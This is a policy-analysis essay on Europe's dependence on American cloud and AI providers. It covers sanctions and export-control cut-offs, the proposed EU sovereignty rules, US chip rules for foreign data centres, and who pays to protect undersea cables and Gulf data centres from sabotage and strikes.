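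Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 70% of the European cloud market, more than their share of the world market, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European providers together have 15%, and the two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each. European providers more than tripled their local revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion, so their share fell from 29% to 15%. It has barely changed since 2022. TelecomTV's *Europe’s cloud players are minnows on their home turf* reports that Synergy's analysts think the gap in scale is now too wide to close and that European firms must settle for niche sovereign services.

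### Sanctions, export controls and the CLOUD Act

The US Treasury can put a person or organisation on a sanctions list, and American companies must then stop serving them, wherever the servers are. Most sanctions programmes bind companies incorporated in the United States and their foreign branches, but not separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries. A German subsidiary might therefore be free to keep serving a sanctioned customer if nobody at the American parent helped. That is hard to arrange if the parent writes the software and runs the login system.

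Companies sometimes cut off a customer even when American law does not require it. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended the email of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU, but not the United States, had sanctioned it. Microsoft restored the service about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

Export controls cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods. Letting a foreigner see controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule.

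The CLOUD Act of 2018 threatens the secrecy of data rather than access to the service. It settled a dispute in which Microsoft had refused to give American investigators emails stored in Dublin. Providers under American jurisdiction must hand over data in their possession or control, even if it is stored abroad, when investigators have a warrant or another legal order. The act gives providers a specific right to object when an order conflicts with the law of a country that has an agreement with Washington. Britain and Australia have such agreements, and the EU began negotiating one in 2019. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent, though he added that this had never happened.

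European ownership doesn't remove this risk entirely. In 2025 a Canadian court ordered the French provider OVHcloud to give data it held in Europe to Canadian police, because the company did business in Canada.

### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 Donald Trump ordered sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague because of its investigations of Israel and the United States. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person sanctioned. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

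Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June that the company had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said that it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. In both versions of events, Khan lost his account and the court as a whole kept its service. The versions differ over who was responsible, and in its statement Microsoft did not say whether the company or the court took the final step.

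That matters for Microsoft's reputation, but less for an ally assessing the risk, because the sanctions caused the disconnection either way. The case is limited evidence of how Washington would treat allied governments, because it was punishing an institution whose authority it rejects. But if it had sanctioned the whole court, Microsoft could not have confined the cut-off to one person. Reuters reported in September 2025 that American officials were considering such court-wide sanctions. The following month the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.

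### The withdrawal of two AI models

The second test case affected far more people. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic publicly released its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but it considered the method narrow and the results no better than other public models could produce.

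The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic could not check nationalities on shared cloud systems, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models kept working, which limited the immediate harm. However, some of the users who lost access were defending allied networks. European governments, companies and research institutions lost access without notice to models they were using to find software flaws, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU had to negotiate with the White House. The British government asked for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*).

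American organisations also got the stronger model back first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of approved entities and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. The list included about 100 American organisations, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026). A Dutch engineer at one of them could therefore use the model before the Dutch government could. The commerce department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

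Nothing suggests the order was aimed at allies. The administration was trying to sell them more American AI through a July 2025 programme that bundles chips, models and tools for friendly countries. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes the clash between the two policies. But an accidental cut-off disrupts a customer as much as a deliberate one and is harder to predict. Allies could not examine the legal basis either, because the government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes.

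The reaction in Europe crossed party lines. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands among the politicians who called for AI sovereignty. But hosting the models in a European data centre would not have helped, because Anthropic switched them off everywhere. To be safe from such a shutdown, a customer needs a model it can run itself or one from a company outside American control. So French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, the French developer.

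### What the EU wants public bodies to buy

Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. It would require every public body to assess the risk of depending on a foreign provider before buying cloud services, and then to choose a service at one of four levels of assurance. The table draws on two Mondaq articles, *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* and *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*.

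| Level | Main requirements | Prospects for American providers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; no duty to report unexploited software flaws to a foreign government | Good; about 70% of existing public-sector workloads |
| 2 | Operating staff and equipment in the EU; certification; disclosure of software suppliers; protection from foreign data demands, sanctions and trade controls | Possible for separately run European services |
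| 3 | EU ownership and control, with citizenship criteria for staff; the Commission can recognise some foreign providers | Poor without recognition or a European owner |
| 4 | Full control over the software supply chain and no foreign interference | Effectively none; about 1% of public services |

If the two estimates are comparable, a little under 30% of public demand would be at levels 2 and 3, so the definitions of those levels matter most commercially. Under level 2, a foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its service will continue, that no foreign government can reach the data, and that sanctions will not affect it. On a strict reading, an American company cannot promise this, because it cannot exempt itself from American law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, has said that the CLOUD Act makes the stricter requirements "difficult to reach". On a looser reading, separate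 subsidiaries and encryption would be enough.

Most critics who call the proposal discriminatory are from outside the EU, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, by Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026), argues instead that it is more likely to preserve the status quo. A public body must move to the higher levels only if its activity helps to preserve "public order", a test Irion and Warso consider far too narrow. Since most demand would stay at a level American providers can meet, their criticism seems fair if the aim is to build up European firms, but weaker if the aim is only to protect the most sensitive services.

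On 11 November, the European Parliament's two lead negotiators published a draft report on the Cloud and AI Development Act. One of them, the Dutch member Reinier van Lanschot, said of Europe's critical systems that "someone else can switch it off". The negotiators want common standards and accredited auditors because they fear providers would otherwise seek certification in the most lenient country, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). The EU hopes to adopt the act in late 2027, so it does not yet impose any purchasing requirements.

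### What the American providers offer

The big providers answer that customers can have local control without giving up American technology. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European operations, and to write this promise into its contracts with European governments. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it had to suspend those operations.

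Amazon went further in separating its operations. Its European Sovereign Cloud opened in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026, and Amazon plans to invest €7.8 billion in it by 2040. German companies with European managers run it, and Amazon designed it to keep working if disconnected from the rest of the company. In France, Google licenses its technology to S3NS, a company controlled by the defence group Thales. S3NS obtained the French government's strictest cloud certification in December 2025.

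These arrangements protect against different things. A promise to go to court helps if a judge suspends the order before it takes effect, but Anthropic obeyed its order the same day, even though it disagreed with it. Encryption helps against data demands if only the customer holds the keys, though it protects data less well while a program is using it. It doesn't help against a cut-off. A separately run cloud is probably the best protection against a sudden cut-off. Over months, though, it would lack security updates from the American parent, and its operators would need to be able to repair software they didn't write. S3NS has the same weakness despite its French owner.

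### What duplication costs

The economic case against separate European clouds is that hyperscalers have the advantage of scale. If Europe splits its demand among many certified providers, each could be too small to offer good AI computing. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that public institutions could end up with providers that cannot support serious AI work. France and Germany backed an earlier attempt, the federated cloud project Gaia-X, but its chief executive admitted that the project never agreed on what digital sovereignty meant.

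Separate clouds can also weaken security. A large provider sees more attacks than a small one and can repair a flaw for all its customers at once. Keeping data only at home puts all of it within reach of a neighbour's missiles. Ukraine changed its law days before Russia's 2022 invasion so that it could move government data to foreign clouds. European clouds would still depend on the United States for new AI chips.

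Whether a sovereign cloud is worth the extra cost depends on the service. Suppose a ministry pays 100 a year for an American cloud, a fully sovereign one costs 20 more, and a cut-off would do 1,000 of damage. The sovereign cloud is worth buying if the chance of a cut-off is above 2% a year. A standby copy of the essential systems might cost only 5 a year and prevent 800 of the damage, so it would be worth buying if the chance were just over 0.6%. If losing the service would do only 50 of damage, the chance would have to be above 40% to justify the sovereign cloud. On these figures, it makes more sense to protect a few vital systems well and keep backups for the next tier than to move everything.

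A somewhat larger European industry would still be useful as a threat. By the formula introduced earlier, raising the European share of the market from 15% to 25% would reduce the loss from a cut-off by about 27%, if American orders could reach all of the 85% that European firms do not hold.

Few results of switching away from American providers have been published, and most involve cheaper products than AI computing. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein expected to save about €15 million in licence fees in 2026 by replacing Microsoft's office software, after spending about €9 million on the change. That supports switching ordinary office work, where good substitutes exist, but it doesn't show that allies could do the same for training large models. The Parliament's negotiators think Europe's problem is more the small size of its providers than a lack of innovation, and the EU's plan to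 triple its data-centre capacity would take five to seven years.

### What host countries owe in return

The United States also depends on the countries that host data centres. It has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in Malaysia over the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that selling computing time was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the user.

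Washington closed this gap in stages. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but let genuine data-centre operators go on using chips they already had. The think tank FDD (2026) complained that the guidance did not require chip sellers to check where their orders ended up. A much broader rule was published on 19 November, according to BIS.

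The new rule applies to data centres outside the United States. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau, or in China or 21 other places under American arms restrictions. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 processors would exceed the limit, as would five racks of its newer GB200 system. The limit is less than half of what the Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy in a year without a licence. It is also small compared with the computing power needed to train a leading model, so the rule should cover most serious projects.

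The rule can also cover chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if an operator in Johor starts renting installed processors to a Chinese developer above the limit, the change of use counts as a new transfer and needs American permission. Operators that already serve such customers on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, so a Chinese social media company can still rent chips to rank videos.

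Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the final user is, because American officials consider the risk of smuggling higher there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report monthly. Singtel, Singapore's main telecoms company, must therefore apply for a licence to import chips that an American competitor in the same building can import without one, although Singtel expects little effect on its own business, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, an adviser to AI companies said that organisations wanting to own their chips, including sovereign AI projects, would have more trouble than those renting from an American cloud. American security policy thus increases the dependence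 on American cloud providers that European governments are trying to reduce.

The host countries bear much of the cost. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The Standard's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data center boom, shares slump* (2026) reports that shares in two Malaysian data-centre builders fell by nearly 20% the day after the curbs were announced. The fall reflects investors' first fears, but one analyst quoted in The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’* expects a "slowdown, not a halt".

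Washington can also reward host countries. In July it approved licence-free exports of AI chips to the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies, citing military cooperation, action against smuggling and a promise of matching investment in American data centres (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). Singapore faces a licence requirement, even though it was one of the first signatories of Pax Silica.

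### Who checks the customers

Companies do most of the checking. A chip seller must obtain evidence that the data centre has investigated who directly and indirectly owns its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide that evidence, the law presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The data centre must investigate who is behind shell companies and resellers, relying mostly on documents supplied by the customer.

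A Chinese developer could evade the threshold by renting 400 H100s from each of three unconnected data centres, staying below the limit at each one while having 1,200 in total. If the sites share work as a single system, the rule adds them together, but an outside inspector would need network records to discover the connection.

Host governments have more power than an American chip seller to demand such records. Malaysia has required permits to export or tranship American AI chips since July 2025, and in November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Washington blacklisted the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six related entities on 24 November over suspected chip diversion, and Malaysia then told its data centres not to serve them. Megaspeed had earlier said its business was lawful. Singapore is also investigating the company,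 but its home ministry complains that American agencies have given it little help despite repeated requests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

Washington will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or blacklisting, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But the law firm WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A bill to give BIS explicit power over remote access passed the House in January 2026, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn, but has not become law. A court could therefore strike down some of the rule's duties after hosts have turned customers away to comply with them.

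The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, since chips installed there have never been exported. A Malaysian operator may therefore have to refuse a Chinese customer that an operator in Virginia could accept if no other American restriction applies.

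## Who defends and repairs data centres and undersea cables?

Cloud customers can lose service even without an order from Washington if an anchor cuts a cable or a drone hits a data centre. Private companies own most of these cables and data centres but have no navies or air defences to protect them. Many of the people who depend on this infrastructure live in other countries and pay nothing to protect it.

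### How a ship repairs a cable

Fishing gear and anchors cause most cable faults. A long-distance cable contains glass fibres and a conductor that carries electricity from the shore to amplifiers along the route. *The Future of Submarine Cable Maintenance* (Constable, Mauldin and Burdette, 2025) reports that about half of all faults are damage to the insulation, which can cut power to the amplifiers even when the fibres are intact.

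Engineers on shore locate a cable fault by timing how long a pulse takes to return from it. A repair ship is usually ready to sail within 24 hours and takes seven or eight days on average to arrive. The crew lifts the cable to the surface and splices in a spare length. If the fault is in a country's waters, the ship may need a permit before starting repairs, which can delay them considerably.

In 2025, 62 ships laid or repaired telecoms cables, not counting Russian vessels and shallow-water barges. Only 19 worked solely on repairs. The largest fleets belong to Alcatel Submarine Networks and Orange Marine of France, SubCom of the United States and Global Marine of Britain, but Asian operators together own 53% of the ships.

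Cable owners often share the cost of keeping repair ships on call in proportion to the length of their cables. Suppose two ships, each with fixed costs of $15 million a year, serve a zone with 100,000 km of cable. Owners pay $300 per kilometre a year, so a 5,000 km cable costs its owner $1.5 million a year even if it never breaks. If other owners retire 20,000 km of cable, the charge rises to $375 per kilometre. Under the alternative, private contracts, the ship operator bears the risk of such retirements. Free-riding is a small problem in either case, because an owner that doesn't pay isn't entitled to repairs.

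But these contracts may not pay for enough new ships. Constable and colleagues expect that 15 repair ships will need replacing by 2040 and that Asia will need up to five more, at a total cost of about $3 billion. A ship lasts about 40 years, while a repair contract usually lasts five, so operators hesitate to invest. Only about a fifth of the industry people the researchers surveyed favoured government support. Most thought ship operators should pay, alone or with cable owners.

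Some governments already put money into the companies that lay and repair undersea cables. The United States pays SubCom $5 million a year for each of two ships the company keeps available for emergencies, and the French state bought control of Alcatel Submarine Networks in 2024.

### What a coastal state may do outside its waters

A country can generally enforce its criminal law against cable sabotage in its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Beyond that, in its exclusive economic zone, it controls fishing and seabed resources, but foreign ships have almost the same freedom as on the high seas.

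The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires countries to make it a crime for their own ships and people to break a cable deliberately or through culpable negligence. It doesn't clearly let a coastal state board a foreign ship suspected of breaking one. After a collision or other "incident of navigation", only the country whose flag the ship flies, or the crew's home countries, may prosecute. Many ships fly the flags of countries that have little interest in prosecuting.

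Finland has tested these limits twice. On 25 December 2024 the tanker Eagle S, registered in the Cook Islands, dragged its anchor across the Gulf of Finland and cut the Estlink 2 power cable to Estonia and four telecoms cables. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case against three officers, ruling that Finnish criminal law did not apply (The Star's *Finnish court dismisses case against crew in Baltic Sea cable breach trial* (2025)).

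An appeals court reversed that decision in August 2026. It accepted that the anchor might first have dropped by accident. But when Finnish officials contacted the ship, the crew falsely said that both anchors were secure and sailed on for about 90 km, cutting four more cables. The court held that this was no longer an accident and that the crime took place in Finland because the damage affected Finland's supplies, according to The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*. The officers, who had already left the country, had until 26 October to seek leave to appeal.

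The second case led to convictions. On 31 December 2025 the cargo ship Fitburg dragged its anchor gear for about 130 km, over nine cables and a gas pipeline, and damaged two telecoms cables. In November 2026 the Helsinki court sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months. The judges found that both men knew the anchor was dragging and that the boatswain helped keep the ship moving for about two hours after Finnish officials first called (Helsinki Times' *Fitburg captain and boatswain sentenced to prison over Baltic Sea cable damage*). The captain will appeal, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026).

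In both cases the crew's conduct after the first call was important evidence. A coastguard that reaches a captain early makes prosecution easier, because the captain can no longer claim not to have noticed. But a crew that stops at once may still be able to call the damage an accident, and the coastal state would then depend on the flag state to act.

The table lists the main recent incidents in the Baltic and around Taiwan. The Baltic entries are based on Malay Mail's *Baltic Sea cable sabotage timeline* (2026), updated with the Finnish rulings.

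| Date | Damage | Suspected ship | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Both cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands | Chinese fishing boat and cargo ship | No prosecution |
| November 2024 | Two Baltic telecoms cables | Yi Peng 3, Chinese | Swedish inquiry found no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing |
| December 2024 | Estlink 2 and four telecoms cables | Eagle S | Dismissed, then revived on appeal |
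| January 2025 | International cable north-east of Taiwan | Shunxing-39, Cameroonian flag, Hong Kong owner | Ship left for South Korea before Taiwan could board it |
| January 2025 | Latvia–Gotland telecoms cable | Vezhen, Maltese flag | Swedish prosecutor ruled it an accident |
| February 2025 | Cable between Taiwan and its Penghu islands | Hong Tai 58, Togolese flag, Chinese crew | Captain sentenced to three years in prison in June 2025 |
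| December 2025 | Two Finland–Estonia telecoms cables | Fitburg | Two convictions, with an appeal expected |
| January 2026 | Lithuania–Latvia telecoms cable | Police boarded one ship | No evidence found against that ship by 5 January |

Repair times varied with the type of cable and the distance to an available repair ship. Operators repaired the Baltic telecoms cables cut in November 2024 in about ten days, but the Estlink 2 power cable was out of service for about six months. The Matsu islands had only limited internet access for about 50 days in 2023 because Taiwan had no repair ship and had to wait for a foreign one.

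Convictions do little to recover the cost. The owners of Estlink 2 want about €105 million from three officers of the ship Eagle S, who are unlikely to have it. Prosecutors did not charge the ship's owner, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and Finland released the ship (gCaptain's *Timeline Of Suspected Underwater Sabotage In Baltic Sea* (2026)).

### Did shared patrols reduce the damage?

NATO began a joint mission called Baltic Sentry in January 2025, with frigates, patrol aircraft and naval drones. The mission also links members' national surveillance systems, according to TRT World's *Baltic Sentry*. Some ships come from NATO's standing naval groups, to which members take turns lending vessels, and others come from coastal states. Sweden, for example, initially offered up to three warships and a surveillance aircraft. Each country pays for what it sends. The United States plays a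 small part in the patrols and added about four dozen Marines in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Marines join NATO mission in the Baltic Sea*.

This fits the theory of free-riding fairly well, since the countries with the most at stake do much of the work. American cloud companies that send data through Baltic cables also benefit without supplying ships.

A NATO spokesman said in June 2026 that the time needed to respond to a suspicious incident had fallen from 17 hours to one (European Pravda, a Ukrainian news site, 2026). A ship dragging its anchor at 10 knots would cover about 315 km in 17 hours but less than 20 km in one. But a quick response doesn't always stop a ship quickly. The Fitburg carried on for two hours after the first call.

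The spokesman also said that NATO had recorded no significant deliberate sabotage of undersea infrastructure in the Baltic region between January 2025 and January 2026. The Fitburg verdict now contradicts this if damage to two telecoms cables counts as significant. Seven cables failed in the two months before the mission began and at least five in the year after, four of them within a few days at the turn of 2026. The patrols may explain the eleven quiet months before those four failures, but the mission began after an unusually bad autumn, so the number of incidents would probably have fallen anyway.

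It's also unclear how much sabotage there was to deter. Officials from several North Sea and Baltic countries told The Record that their governments were increasingly confident that the incidents were accidents and that the Kremlin had not directed them. A finding that two sailors acted deliberately doesn't show that Moscow ordered it. But Euronews' *NATO allies successfully foil Russian undersea cable sabotage mission* (2026) reported in September that allies had stopped a Russian operation, so the threat is real.

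Patrols are easier to justify for power cables than for data cables whose traffic can be rerouted. In the Fitburg case, the Helsinki court awarded only about €1.9 million in joint damages, far less than a frigate costs to run for a year. A single break in a power cable like Estlink 2 can cost more than fifty times that amount. Where other cables can take over the traffic, keeping spare capacity and repair ships may be cheaper than guarding every route.

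### European money and NATO's 1.5%

The European Commission's February 2025 action plan on cable security covers prevention, detection, repair and deterrence, and includes the idea of a reserve fleet of emergency repair ships. A year later the Commission set aside €347 million for cable projects, including portable repair equipment to be kept at ports. The whole sum would buy about three new repair ships at the prices Constable and colleagues give, so the plan can help fill gaps but cannot replace the commercial fleet.

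National budgets could provide much more. At their June 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO's members promised to spend 5% of GDP a year on defence and related needs by 2035, although Spain said it could meet its military obligations with much less. At least 3.5% is for core defence, such as troops and weapons. Up to 1.5% may go to protecting critical infrastructure and networks, civil preparedness, innovation and the defence industry. A repair ship or a backup site for government data could plausibly count towards that 1.5%.

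These sums are much larger than what cables need. Finland's economy is worth roughly €280 billion, so 1.5% of it would be about €4.2 billion a year. One year of that would more than cover the $3 billion that the world's repair fleet is expected to need by 2040.

But the category is so broad that a government could reach 1.5% without protecting anything new, by relabelling roads, ports and computer systems it already planned to fund. Britain said in 2025 that it expected to reach 4.1% of GDP in 2027, which implied finding the full 1.5% within two years, probably mostly from existing programmes. Some Italian politicians wanted to count a €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily as military infrastructure.

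NATO's spending target may also encourage governments to choose the wrong way of paying for repairs. A government that buys a repair ship can presumably count the cost towards the target, but one that makes telecoms companies pay for the same ship probably can't. Members must send NATO annual plans and will review the targets in 2029. A list of new projects, with results such as shorter repair times, would be harder to game than a percentage.

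### What happened to data centres in the Gulf

An attack on a data centre can destroy the data stored there, whereas damage to a cable leaves the data at either end intact. On 1 March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. Reuters called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a big American technology company's data centre, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

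About 60 AWS services failed in the region, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Affected services included banking, payments, ride-hailing, food delivery and business software (*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*).

Cloud companies try to survive such failures by dividing a region into availability zones, each with one or more data centres. A customer with copies in two zones can keep working if one zone fails. In Bahrain, however, the war disrupted a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. AWS had been advising customers to leave the region since March, and most had done so.

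In September AWS said it could not restore any data customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones.

Iran had meanwhile widened its threats. On 11 March a news outlet linked to its Revolutionary Guard listed 29 sites of American technology companies as targets, and on 31 March the Guard threatened 18 companies. On 2 April the Guard claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Dubai's government first dismissed the claim, then confirmed that debris had hit the building after local air defences intercepted the attack, according to a news report reposted by the blog reallyducksoup (2026). Israel and the United States also struck two data centres in Tehran, one of them linked to the Guard (Noon Post's *Billions Under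 Fire* (2026)).

The host states therefore provided air defence, although the UAE had bought its main long-range systems from the United States. Denník Štandard's *Middle East* reports that Amazon asked the UAE and Bahrain for stronger protection, and that Gulf monarchies did not then classify data centres as strategic sites.

Amazon and its customers bore much of the loss. The company waived its March charges in the two regions, worth an estimated $150 million, and was still not billing customers there in May, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. The waiver did little for any customer that lost its only copy of a database. Standard commercial insurance policies exclude acts of war (Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push*), and Yahoo Finance's *Amazon loses $150M after drones hit its data centers* reported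 that Amazon's insurance did not cover the damage.

### Who should pay?

The argument for making the host state defend data centres is that it already has the missiles and radars. Marks, in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, points out that Gulf states have long defended refineries and desalination plants, and argues that data centres are no harder to protect. The host also gains investment and computing power, and nobody else can legally run air defences on its territory without its consent. But when Iran attacked Gulf states that hosted American bases, it was retaliating for a war that the United States and Israel had begun. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had chosen Amazon's Bahrain site because the company supported the American military, according to BOL News' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*. Bahrain can reasonably ask why it should pay for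 a danger that came largely from American policy.

In CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, Emily Harding proposes a larger role for the provider's home state. Harding wants Washington to treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States, share intelligence with the companies sooner, and consider acting as a backup insurer. The threat of retaliation might deter a country at peace with the United States, but it would have done little more to deter Iran in March, when American forces were already bombing it. Cheap public insurance could also encourage companies to build in dangerous places, so premiums would need to reflect the risk.

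Making a company pay to protect its data centres gives it a reason to choose carefully where to build and how far apart to keep its backups. Arab News reports that security measures are expected to add 15–20% to the capital cost of new Gulf data centres. The UAE is considering dispersing the planned Stargate AI campus, putting some of it underground and protecting it with interceptors. But a company can pay for concrete and backups more easily than for a missile battery, which would also protect its neighbours.

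Users would eventually pay much of a company's extra cost through higher prices. That seems fair, since they receive the service and know better than the provider which data they must not lose. They can keep a copy in another country if the law allows. But a small business cannot judge how likely a drone strike is, and the people who use its app or bank with it have even less say in how the data is protected.

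Some customers also create more risk than others. The American military runs some of its AI on AWS, and a data centre that serves an army is a more attractive target, which endangers its other customers. If users are to pay according to the risk they create, armed forces should pay more than hospitals or keep their work in separate buildings.
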